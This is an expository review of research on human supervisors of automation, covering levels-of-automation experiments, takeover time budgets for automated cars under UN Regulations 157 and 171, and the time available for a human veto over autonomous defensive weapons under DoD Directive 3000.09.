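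If doing some of the work helps the supervisor, a designer needs to know which part to leave. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) divides control into four functions, which are monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. It assigns each function to the person, the computer or both, in ten combinations from manual control to full automation.

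Two years earlier, Kaber and Endsley described what appears to be the same experiment in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. Thirty students earned rewards for eliminating colored boxes that moved toward the center of a screen, and lost points for boxes that reached the center. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all. In two of the four 10-minute trials, the automation failed three times, and participants worked by hand for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen and asked questions.

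| Function | When the automation worked | Recovery or awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the choice | Computer help gave the largest gain | Recovery was worse if people had been removed from this function |
| Generating options | Sharing was worse than leaving it to the person or the computer alone | No clear effect |
| Selecting an option | The computer improved performance only slightly | Understanding was better if the computer selected |

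Batch processing, in which participants lined up several boxes in advance and the computer worked through them, was one of the most productive arrangements but also one of the worst for recovery. When the computer failed, these participants took longer to regain control and dealt with fewer boxes by hand. Kaber and Endsley thought that they had missed what was happening at that moment because they were planning ahead. People who had handled one box at a time recovered better. A supervisor who plans the work but doesn't carry it out may be out of the loop even when busy.

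The results on awareness contradict those from the navigation task, where automating decisions reduced understanding. This is likely because the students with the boxes had little time to look around, and having a computer make some of the choices gave them more time. But with "automated decision making", another arrangement that let people line up boxes in advance, participants recovered poorly even though they understood the situation relatively well.

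These comparisons between levels are based on little data. If the experimenters spread the trials evenly, each of the ten levels had only six trials with failures.

Pilots in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) also did better when they kept the final decision. The computer located and identified a target, then either the pilot or the computer decided when to release the weapon. Pilots who made this decision responded faster on a monitoring task than those with full automation. Both automated conditions led to less tracking error than manual control, so pilots who kept the decision still got at least some of the benefit of automation.

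### Eighteen experiments pooled

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They distinguished four stages of work: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a machine might flag abnormal symptoms, diagnose the illness from them, recommend a treatment and deliver the drug through a pump. The degree of automation rises when a machine takes on later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

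Few of the original studies reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each study, giving the same rank to conditions that did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. It is 1 if performance improves with every step up in automation and −1 if it worsens with every step.

Suppose, as an invented example, that supervisors of three increasingly automated systems recover in 4, 5 and 9 seconds, and only the last group differs significantly from the others. Of the three possible pairs, one is a tie and the other two show worse recovery with more automation, so

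$$\tau = \frac{0-2}{\sqrt{3 \times 2}} = -0.82.$$

Recovery times of 4.0, 4.1 and 4.5 seconds would give the same tau if the same differences were significant. Tau therefore measures how consistently recovery worsens as automation increases, and an engineer can't use it to work out how many seconds to add to a time budget.

| Measure | Average tau | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
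| Main task after the automation fails | −0.34 | 9 |
| Other tasks while the automation works | +0.29 | 8 |
| Workload | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

More automation helped supervisors while the automation worked but left them worse off when it failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that bigger trees fall harder. All the averages in the table are statistically significant except the one for workload, which is just short of significance (p = 0.056).

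Onnasch and colleagues found that the trade-off was sharpest when the machine went from analyzing information to selecting the action. In six studies that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. They recommended that people stay involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from failures is a serious concern. They also rejected the rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because each step up seems to bring both a benefit and a drawback.

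The −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it appears, because only two of the six studies have a score for performance after a failure (−0.82 and −1), and both come from Onnasch and Manzey's own research group. The recommendation is plausible and fits the navigation experiment, but the pooled data do not establish that action selection is the critical boundary. The experiment with the boxes suggests that taking execution away from the supervisor can do as much harm.

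### Professional crews in a plant simulator

Only three of the 18 experiments tested experts, and most of the others tested students on simplified tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) therefore looked for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-plant simulator. Eight crews ran test procedures on the pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three increasingly automated versions of a computerized guide. A valve failed in each scenario.

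The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and their handling of the failure did not get measurably worse. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work. In an earlier article, they argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory results may not apply to them.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the valve had failed, while the computerized guide had worked throughout. A working guide might well help a crew find a fault in the plant. They also pointed out that the awareness questionnaire was about which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews reported feeling more out of the loop with more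 automation. With eight crews, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is larger than about 1.2 standard deviations, so this one could have missed a substantial loss.

Endsley mostly agreed with Wickens but thought the valve failure was a fair test, because faults in surrounding equipment often cause problems for automation in real use. She objected instead that crews would hardly be surprised by a second valve fault after seeing the first, and that they had no competing tasks. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They have since answered that no measure of situation awareness has been sufficiently validated for process control, so the same criticism applies to the measures their critics prefer.

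For someone judging a human fallback, the objection about the valve is decisive, because the guide never stopped working and the crews never had to take over from it. The experiment supports giving operators a reliable aid for handling plant faults, but it doesn't show that professionals are ready when the aid itself fails. There is little direct evidence on that. In an experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman, 20 experienced air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better with an automated aid than by hand when the aid was right. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than by hand, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

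Giving the machine more of the work can be safer even where it makes the supervisor worse at taking over. Suppose that one machine leaves the choice of action to its supervisor and fails once every 1,000 hours, and that the supervisor rescues 90 percent of the failures. That leaves one unrescued failure every 10,000 hours. A more automated machine fails once every 5,000 hours, but its supervisor rescues only 60 percent of the failures, which leaves one every 12,500 hours. The second machine is slightly safer, but it would be more dangerous if its supervisor rescued fewer than half the failures. A manufacturer that measured the rescue rate on an early, less automated prototype could easily get this comparison wrong, so it has to measure the rate again whenever the machine takes on more of the work.

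### Handing the task back at intervals

Designers who cannot leave the supervisor a permanent share of the work can return all of it for short periods, as Bainbridge proposed for process plants. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tried this in 1996 with a multitask flight simulation. Participants caught few of the automation's failures during their first 40 minutes with it. Some then did the automated task by hand for 10 minutes. When the automation came back on, they caught significantly more failures than those who had not done the task by hand.

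David Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, gives less reason for optimism. Thirty people did a simulated control task while watching a gauge. Kaber varied the level of automation and the share of the session it was on, from none to all. The share of time clearly affected workload and how well people watched the gauge, but it had little effect on situation awareness or the main task. Performance was best when the automation stayed on throughout.

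The two results are compatible because the first experiment counted detected failures, while the second measured awareness and overall performance. A period of manual control may remind people to check the task without giving them a lasting understanding of it. They also lose some of the benefit of automation during that period. How the period begins may also matter. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, participants did better during automated periods when the computer had suggested automation than when it had imposed it. However, a supervisor who can refuse a suggestion to resume manual control may never do so.

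Each time a car returns control, the driver has to take over, and drivers in the Leeds simulator steered unsteadily for more than half a minute after doing so. A car could limit this risk by handing over on a straight, empty road with plenty of warning. The driver would then get some of the practice that makes second takeovers faster than first ones. Regular hand flying has a similar purpose for pilots, though it does little for their ability to diagnose a failure. However, drivers who bought a Level 3 car so that they could read are unlikely to welcome the interruption, and experimenters have yet to show that calm handovers prepare drivers for an urgent one.

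### Watching the driver

A Level 2 driver's only job is to watch, which is the part of the work that people do worst. In an experiment by de Winter and Stanton, drivers of partly automated cars responded quickly to conspicuous events such as a stop sign or a crossing pedestrian, but often did not react when the automation failed while the car was moving slowly. Automation usually made driving less effortful and improved drivers' performance on a second task. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings on whether drivers generally look away from the road more with partial automation, though some studies report a marked increase.

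Regulators have responded by requiring cars to monitor the driver. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems". The car must check whether the driver is engaged and give a warning within 5 seconds of the driver looking away. If the driver does not respond, the warnings escalate and the car eventually stops itself. In practice, a car needs a camera to tell where the driver is looking.

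A car traveling at 120 km/h on a motorway covers about 167 meters in the five seconds before the first warning is due. A shorter limit would catch more lapses but would also produce more warnings for drivers who are reading a road sign or checking a mirror.

Reminders made drivers on the Volvo test track watch the road more, although many still hit the obstacle. Drivers also adapt to reminders. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who had each driven a Tesla with partial automation for about a month. They soon learned to respond before a warning escalated, but as the weeks passed, they also looked away and did other things more often just before and after the reminders. The car sensed force on the wheel rather than the hand itself, so about half the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel,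 and such warnings teach drivers to nudge it.

The navigation experiment suggests a more basic limit to attention monitoring. Its participants had noticed the facts but lost track of what they meant, and a camera pointed at a driver's eyes cannot detect that. Monitoring is still worth having to detect phone use and sleep, but a manufacturer cannot use a high share of time with eyes on the road as evidence that drivers will step in when they should.

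### Showing what the automation is about to do

A supervisor who can see what the machine is going to do can object before it acts. A car heading for a stopped truck at a steady speed looks the same whether it is about to brake or has failed to detect the truck. If the display shows that the car will keep its speed, an attentive driver can recognize the mistake a few seconds earlier. Researchers call this property of a display "transparency". A widely used model by Chen and colleagues distinguishes displays of the automation's goal, the reasons for its actions, and the predicted outcome.

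Wickens has argued that transparency could ease the trade-off between routine performance and recovery. Slides hosted by NASA raise the question of whether it might be a "free lunch", improving people's response to failures without giving up any of the benefits of automation. Several reviews have found that transparency can improve situation awareness and sometimes recovery. In Wang's simulator, though, showing the car's plans did less for awareness than showing what it had detected. Jamieson and Skraaning have called for less exuberance about transparency. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that the type of display made a difference in their 18 experiments, but they had too few studies to rule it out.

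Giving drivers more information may have a drawback, because they can use the attention it frees for something else. Researchers gave 30 people different amounts of information during semi-automated driving, from none, to a status update, to an update with a suggested action. With more information, participants trusted the automation more and did better at a secondary task. This is a benefit as long as the display is right, but if it is wrong, a driver who relies on it may be looking at the secondary task when the car makes a mistake. To find out whether a display helps drivers act as the fallback, an experimenter therefore has to include failures that the display doesn't reveal and count how many drivers catch them with and without the display.

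## Setting a time budget that covers slow responders

A designer who knows what the automation cannot do still has to decide how early the car should alert the driver to take over. If the time budget is only the average takeover time from an experiment plus the time the maneuver needs, every driver who is slower than average will have too little time.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose, as an illustration, that drivers take 3.0 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Takeover times cannot be negative but can be very long, so a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail on the right, describes them better than a normal one. The logarithm of the takeover time then has the variance and mean

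$$\sigma^2 = \ln\left(1 + \left(\frac{1.5}{3.0}\right)^2\right) = 0.223, \qquad \mu = \ln 3.0 - \frac{0.223}{2} = 0.987.$$

With $\sigma = 0.472$, the share of drivers who need more than 7 seconds is

$$P(T > 7) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln 7 - 0.987}{0.472}\right) = 1 - \Phi(2.03) = 0.021,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 2 percent of drivers would have done nothing by the time the car reached the obstacle. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put this share at only 0.4 percent.

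The drivers who do respond also need time to complete the maneuver. If it takes 4 seconds, a driver with a 7-second budget has to begin within 3 seconds, and 41 percent begin later than that.

| Time budget | No response within the budget | Less than 4 s left at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 9% | 98% |
| 7 s | 2% | 41% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 4% |
| 12 s | 0.08% | 1% |
| 15 s | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The example's assumptions are realistic. In 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean takeover time was about 1.12 times the median, the same ratio as in this example. The mean and standard deviation were also highly correlated, so whatever slows the average driver probably delays the slowest drivers even more. For the maneuver, Liang and colleagues cite an experiment that tested takeover buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that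 kept collisions below a preset rate.

The table uses the same takeover times for every budget, but drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. McDonald and colleagues found that the average rises by 0.27 seconds for each extra second of budget. At that rate, drivers who averaged 3.0 seconds with a 7-second budget would average 4.35 seconds with a 12-second budget. If the spread grows in proportion, about 6 percent would have less than 4 seconds left, instead of 1 percent. Experimenters therefore have to measure takeover times with the budget the car will provide.

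Small experiments also reveal little about the slowest drivers. Many of the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled had about 20 participants. A group of that size has only an 18 percent chance of including anyone from the slowest 1 percent of drivers. An experimenter needs 299 participants for a 95 percent chance of including even one.

### How slow drivers can be

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured non-urgent takeovers, such as those before a planned motorway exit. Their 26 drivers each drove once while reading a newspaper and once while monitoring the car, and their takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. They took significantly longer when reading, and their times varied more. In its summary of the experiment, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the University of Southampton advises designers to consider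 the range of times and not only the average.

The slowest response was not necessarily a failure, since some drivers may have waited on purpose. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) describes what appears to be the same simulator experiment, in which the experimenters told drivers to follow a request only when they felt it was safe. On the other hand, requests to hand over or resume control came every 30 to 45 seconds, so these drivers were well practiced.

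The median time in that simulator was 4.56 seconds, and the middle half of the times spanned only 1.63 seconds. Under a log-normal curve fitted to those two figures, a response of more than 25 seconds would be almost impossible. But the slowest drivers may be doing something different from everyone else, such as finishing an article. If so, the times of typical drivers cannot predict theirs, and the 0.1 percent in the last row of the table may be unreliable.

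Urgency shortens the longest takeover times, but some drivers still take much longer than the median. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, summarize Eriksson and Stanton's review of earlier experiments. In urgent situations, drivers took a median of 2.5 seconds to resume control, but some took up to 15. Without time pressure, the medians were 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer, depending on what the drivers were doing.

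### Takeover time plus buffer

In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues divide the budget into two parts:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{takeover time} + \text{takeover buffer}.$$

Liang and colleagues want designers to choose the buffer in advance and add it to the driver's predicted takeover time, whereas experimenters usually calculate the buffer afterwards. In ten studies that recommended a time budget, takeover times averaged 2.65 seconds and buffers 6.00 seconds, so the average recommendation was 8.65 seconds. More than two thirds of that is for what happens after the driver takes over. In the illustrative case, that budget would still leave 12 percent of drivers with less than the 4 seconds they need.

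The recommendations that Liang and colleagues list range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers tested different budgets. In eight of the 11 studies, the researchers recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tested. Those who compared 4 and 7 seconds recommended 7, those who compared 4 and 8 recommended 8, and those who went up to 15 recommended 15. The 15-second study alone raises the average buffer from 5.3 to 6.0 seconds. Most of these experiments therefore show that longer budgets were better than shorter ones, but not how long a budget needs to be.

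Researchers also had different goals. One team wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe, and settled on 10 seconds after testing budgets from 3 to 60. Another asked older people, who preferred 45 seconds to 15. Zhang and colleagues report that, among earlier reviewers, Radlmayr and Bengler considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, while Walch and others thought 10 seconds adequate.

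Liang and colleagues argue that a very long time budget can backfire. They propose an inverted-U relationship in which takeovers improve as the budget grows and then slowly get worse. They suggest experiments to measure this curve, but nobody has yet established where it peaks. Their argument for the decline is mostly about comfort, efficiency and attention. For example, drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. In an experiment on two-stage warnings, drivers preferred an interval of 7 seconds, and with 9 seconds they gave more attention to their other task. Tan and Zhang's participants also understood less of the scene when a very early request led them to take over far from the exit.

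This evidence does not show that drivers with 15 seconds crash more than drivers with 10. If designers worry that drivers will ignore or forget an early request, they can still give slow drivers plenty of time and have the car repeat the request more insistently. In the sleep experiment by Tomzig and colleagues, a tone sounded every 5 seconds after the request and continuously from the 25th second, and the car stopped after 30 seconds.

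The larger obstacle is that the car needs early warning of the problem. At 120 km/h, a 12-second budget requires 400 meters of warning. A car can have that for an exit or for roadworks on its map, but not for a crash that becomes visible only when the vehicle ahead swerves aside. Liang and colleagues accept that in such emergencies the car should act or issue a request at once, because there is no time to allocate.

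### Fitting the budget to the driver

If a car could predict which drivers would be slow, it could ask them earlier to take over and leave the others undisturbed. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, developed a rule for this from a simulator experiment with 57 people, apparently the same one used to compare situation awareness with spare capacity. The drivers had 7 seconds to take over, and after each takeover they said how much more or less time they would have liked.

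The drivers all avoided a crash, but most wanted more than 7 seconds. Those who had taken up to about 3 seconds to take over wanted a median buffer of 6.35 seconds, and slower drivers wanted 5.30. The rule adds the matching buffer to the predicted takeover time. A driver with a predicted time of 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one with a predicted time of 4 seconds would get 9.30.

Just past the boundary, the rule oddly gives slower drivers less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. A designer who wanted to protect slow drivers would have to smooth out this step or use the larger buffer for everyone.

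Liang and colleagues also concluded that buffers of 5 to 6 seconds were best and that longer ones would add little. The experiment is a weak test of this because every driver had the same 7-second budget. Only drivers who took over in 1 to 2 seconds had a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds, and they may have been more skilled or had an easier situation. The experiment also could not test buffers longer than 7 seconds.

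Liang and colleagues checked the rule by comparing its budgets with those drivers had said they wanted. Its average error was 13 percent smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget. But they appear to have derived the rule from the same preferences. Most drivers also wanted more than 7 seconds, so a fixed 9-second budget might have done just as well. Nobody has driven with the adaptive budget, so its effect on safety is unknown.

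Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, likewise based their proposals for adaptive takeover requests on experiments with fixed settings. In one simulator experiment, 29 people did tasks on a tablet and had 7 seconds to respond to each request, which appeared either in their view of the road or on a display beside the steering wheel. They missed 18 of about 230 requests, and 15 of those 18 appeared beside the steering wheel.

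When drivers answered a request, they took only 0.19 seconds longer on average with the lower display. When Gomaa and colleagues counted each missed request as a 7-second response, the difference grew to 0.62 seconds. The number of missed requests matters more than either average for setting a time budget, because an extra second or two may not help a driver who has not noticed the warning.

The drivers' gaze gave some indication of who would miss a request. Gomaa and colleagues sorted the drivers into two groups of similar size, and the group that spent less time looking at the road accounted for 14 of the 18 missed requests. This suggests that a camera could help a car choose a louder or earlier alert. However, the groups were not very distinct, and the researchers sorted the drivers after the drives, so they have not yet shown that this method can identify slow drivers in advance.

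Other signals look less promising. In a second experiment, with 37 people and budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds, Gomaa and colleagues estimated mental workload from brain activity, but the estimate did not differ reliably between budgets, tasks or road environments. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, recorded brain activity, heart rate and skin conductance while drivers had a conversation, did a memory task or only monitored the car. Drivers reported less mental demand with the memory task than with no task, and both tasks reduced some measures of skin response, the opposite of what one would expect from a harder task.

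The type of hazard affected drivers' behavior much more than the tasks did. Drivers took about 15 seconds to complete the maneuver when a pedestrian appeared, and about 6.5 seconds less for a crash. Azimi and colleagues suggest that a moving pedestrian is harder to predict. The pedestrian seems to have come first in each drive, so practice may also explain some of the difference. Still, identifying the hazard ahead may be a better way to estimate how much time a driver needs than measuring the driver's pulse.

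In their review, Liang and colleagues similarly rate the traffic situation, data from the automation, and sensors in the steering wheel and pedals as widely validated predictors of takeover time. They consider gaze and physiological signals still emerging.

Even a good prediction of a driver's takeover time would not remove the need for a margin. In the illustrative case, a car with no information about the driver needs a budget of about 12 seconds to give 99 percent of drivers the 4 seconds they need for the maneuver. If the car could predict half the variance in the logarithm of takeover times, which would be a considerable achievement, it would still need a budget of 9.8 seconds for a driver with a typical predicted time of 2.7 seconds. Adding only the maneuver time to the prediction would give a budget of 6.7 seconds, and half of such drivers would start the maneuver too late.

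Designers can also save time by helping the driver decide. Eriksson and colleagues had 25 people take over as their car approached a slow vehicle while a group of faster cars came up in the next lane. The seat vibrated, and some drives added an overlay on the road. One overlay marked the next lane as free or blocked, and another used an arrow to show whether to change lanes or brake. Neither overlay made the first reaction significantly faster, but both led to more correct decisions. This seems a sound use of whatever information the car still has when it requests a takeover. An overlay that marked an occupied lane as free would be dangerous, since drivers might follow it without checking.

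### From the simulator to the road

Nearly all the figures above come from simulators, where a slow response cannot hurt anyone. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton therefore repeated their experiment with 12 people in a Tesla Model S on two British motorways.

| Time to resume control | Simulator, 26 people | Motorway, 12 people |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

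Drivers were about 1.5 seconds faster on the road than in the simulator, but one cannot use this difference to correct other simulator results. In the simulator, drivers had to press a touchscreen button, while in the Tesla they could brake, steer or push a lever. The Tesla drivers had also completed extra training for insurance purposes, and a safety driver sat beside them. Any of these differences could have made them faster.

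The researchers reported strong correlations between the two sets of times, but they had sorted each set from fastest to slowest before comparing them, and two sorted lists almost always correlate strongly. The simulator and the motorway also had different drivers. The correlations therefore show that the two distributions have a similar shape, with a long tail in both, but not that people who are slow in a simulator are also slow on the road. They provide less support than they seem to for the researchers' conclusion that simulators have high relative validity, which means that effects go in the same direction as on the road even if their size differs. To show that reading delays drivers equally in both places, an experimenter would have to vary the task in both.

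Reports from companies that test automated cars on public roads contain much shorter times. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in which the averages for four manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Google reported in 2015 that its test drivers responded in 0.84 seconds on average across 272 events. But these drivers were professionals whose job was to watch for failures. Their times are useful for planning a test program with trained safety drivers, and they suggest how quickly an alert person can respond. They are of almost no use for estimating how long a customer who is reading when the request comes will take.

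Some cars on the road give drivers far less time to take over than experimenters do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars in situations where the automation could not keep its lane. On average, one car issued a takeover request 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than the fastest of the 520 group-average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, which was 0.69 seconds. A driver who is expected to watch the road therefore has to notice the drift without the request, which is at best a late alarm.

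### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, deals with slow drivers by specifying what the car must do if nobody responds to a takeover request, which it calls a "transition demand". According to the rules quoted in Eriksson's slides for the European L3Pilot project, the car must perform a minimal risk maneuver, starting no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. During the maneuver, it must minimize the risk to its occupants and other road users.

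The time budget must therefore cover stopping the car as well as the 10 seconds. When a limit is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the regulation requires the car to issue the request early enough to stop before the limit if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 meters in 10 seconds. It needs another 163 meters to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal maximum for this maneuver. The request must therefore come at least 524 meters before the limit, which is a time budget of 14.5 seconds.

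The regulation also allows for situations when 10 seconds would be too long to wait. After a severe failure of the automation or the vehicle, the car may begin the minimal risk maneuver immediately. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself. For a less urgent unexpected event, such as sudden heavy rain, the car requests a takeover as soon as it detects the event. A car that meets this regulation should not leave its driver to handle an emergency like the one in the BMW experiment.

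In the illustrative case, about 0.3 percent of drivers would not have responded after 10 seconds, which would mean roughly 2,700 stops per million requests. A car stopped in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it, but this is still much better than a car that reaches its limit with nobody in control.

Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds to resume control, according to Liang and colleagues. A Level 3 system with this time budget assumes that the driver is awake, in the driver's seat and able to notice the request. In UDV's experiment, 10 seconds was enough for most distracted drivers to switch off the automation, but too short for many of them to check the mirror or the speedometer. Even 15 seconds was too short for drivers who had been asleep.

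A driver who responds in time may still be unable to deal with the situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake and then did nothing more to avoid a collision. It also cites two research groups that found drivers could hardly ever regain stable control in some situations and recommended that the car stop without issuing a takeover request. If pressing the brake switches off the automation, the car may lose its own means of avoiding a crash before the driver has taken over. A safer design would keep emergency braking and steering available until the driver has shown control of the car.

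## Judging whether a human can supervise time-critical weapons

An automated car can brake to a stop if its driver does not respond, but a weapon defending a ship has no such option, because the incoming missile will keep coming if the weapon does nothing. Some defensive weapons therefore select and engage targets by themselves unless a person stops them. Once the crew of a US warship puts its Phalanx gun into automatic mode, the gun detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without further commands. The Patriot air defense system has a similar mode for launching interceptors. The supervisor's task is to veto a wrong engagement, such as one against a friendly aircraft.

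### How many seconds a veto has

Suppose a radar detects an object 15 km away that is heading straight for it. At 300 m/s the object arrives in 50 seconds, and at 900 m/s in about 17. The supervisor gets only part of that time, because the machine has to identify the object and the interceptor has to reach it at a safe distance. If the weapon waits as long as possible before firing, the time left for a veto is

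$$w = \frac{R - r}{v} - \frac{r}{u} - m,$$

where $R$ is the distance at detection, $r$ the shortest acceptable distance for the interception, $v$ the object's speed, $u$ the interceptor's average speed and $m$ the machine's processing time. The table uses invented but simple values of 2 km for $r$, 800 m/s for $u$ and 4 seconds for $m$.

| Seconds after detection | Object at 300 m/s | Object at 900 m/s |
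|---|---|---|
| Machine has identified the object | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Latest launch | 40.8 | 11.9 |
| Interception at 2 km | 43.3 | 14.4 |
| Arrival if nothing stops it | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Time left for a veto | 36.8 | 7.9 |

Tripling the object's speed cuts the supervisor's time by almost four fifths, because the machine still takes 4 seconds and the interceptor 2.5. That time also depends heavily on the detection distance. If a hill hides the faster object until it is 10 km away, the supervisor has 2.4 seconds.

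A crew would also want time for a second shot in case the first one misses. If the crew allows 2 seconds to see whether the first interceptor has hit, the supervisor's time for the slower object falls to about 31 seconds. For the faster one, the first interceptor would have to leave 2.4 seconds after detection, before the machine has identified anything. Time spent considering a veto therefore reduces the time left for a second shot, and a weapon that fires as soon as it can leaves no time for a veto before launch. The supervisor gains a few seconds if the interceptor can destroy itself in flight on command, but a gun does not allow this because its shells cannot be stopped after firing.

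An attacker can shorten the time further by sending many objects at once, called a saturation attack. If 12 of the slower objects arrive together, the supervisor has about 3 seconds for each. Systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a tank are the extreme case. A rocket fired from 100 meters away at 300 m/s arrives in a third of a second, so the crew's only real decision is whether to switch the system on.

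### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on these weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon also lets operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even after the weapon has failed. Whether a weapon meets that condition depends on how fast people respond and whether it has a stop button.

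Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or other platforms with people on board against time-critical or saturation attacks, if the weapons target objects, not people. It also exempts those that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, whether or not the attack is time-critical.

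The exemption has grown since 2012, when the Department of Defense limited it to local defense of manned installations and onboard defense of manned platforms. The 2023 edition added defense of uncrewed vehicles and "networked" defense, in which the weapon can be somewhere other than the installation it protects. An operator next to such a weapon may know less about what is happening at the installation than one at the installation would.

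Before a weapon is fielded, the senior reviewers must verify that its displays, procedures and training have been shown to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The exempt weapons, which leave the least time for human judgment, skip this senior review but still need realistic testing, a legal review and trained operators. The exemption is practical, because navies have relied on such defenses for decades and a ship without them may sink. But the directive sets no minimum time for a veto and does not specifically require anyone to measure how often operators stop a wrong engagement in time.

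These provisions may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026) put the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update. The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, but it does not specify how quickly they must be able to do so.

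A weapon's formal category can also hide what it is able to do. A semi-autonomous weapon is supposed to engage only targets that an operator has selected, but Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some fielded weapons are semi-autonomous only by doctrine and are technically able to act alone.

Congress has considered stricter wording. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the panel's proposal would require methods for intervention or termination, adequate monitoring data for the people in control, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The first two would help a supervisor, but manual control is of little use against an object that arrives in 17 seconds.

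### Five premises

Anyone who relies on a human veto to prevent wrong engagements is assuming that:

1. the supervisor notices that something is wrong, or something alerts them to it;
2. the supervisor understands the situation well enough to recognize the mistake;
3. the supervisor knows the right action;
4. the supervisor acts before the deadline;
5. the result is acceptable if the supervisor does nothing.

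The first four conditions must all hold for the supervisor to stop a wrong engagement. If each held in 90 percent of the cases where the earlier ones held, the supervisor would stop only 66 percent of wrong engagements.

Misidentified targets are hard to notice, even if the weapon sounds an alert before it fires. People rarely miss a loud alert, but the same alert comes before every engagement, right or wrong, so a misidentified target is a silent failure. The supervisor has to pick it out from a series of engagements that all look alike. Supervisors in the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues and on the Volvo test track often failed to catch silent failures.

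To recognize the mistake, the supervisor also needs information that the machine lacks or has misread. If the console shows only the machine's track and label, the supervisor can do little except agree. A radio call to another unit or a check against flight plans might show whether the label is right, but either could easily take longer than 7.9 seconds. Drivers taking over from automation needed at least 8 seconds to match the ability of continuous drivers to anticipate hidden hazards, even though they could see the road for themselves.

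Even the third premise, which seems the safest because a veto takes one button, may not hold. The supervisor may have to choose between holding fire on a single object and taking the whole system out of automatic mode, and leaving automatic mode could expose a ship to other missiles. Pilots who had a trim runaway in Beringer and Harris's simulator faced a similar difficulty, because disconnecting the autopilot was only part of the remedy.

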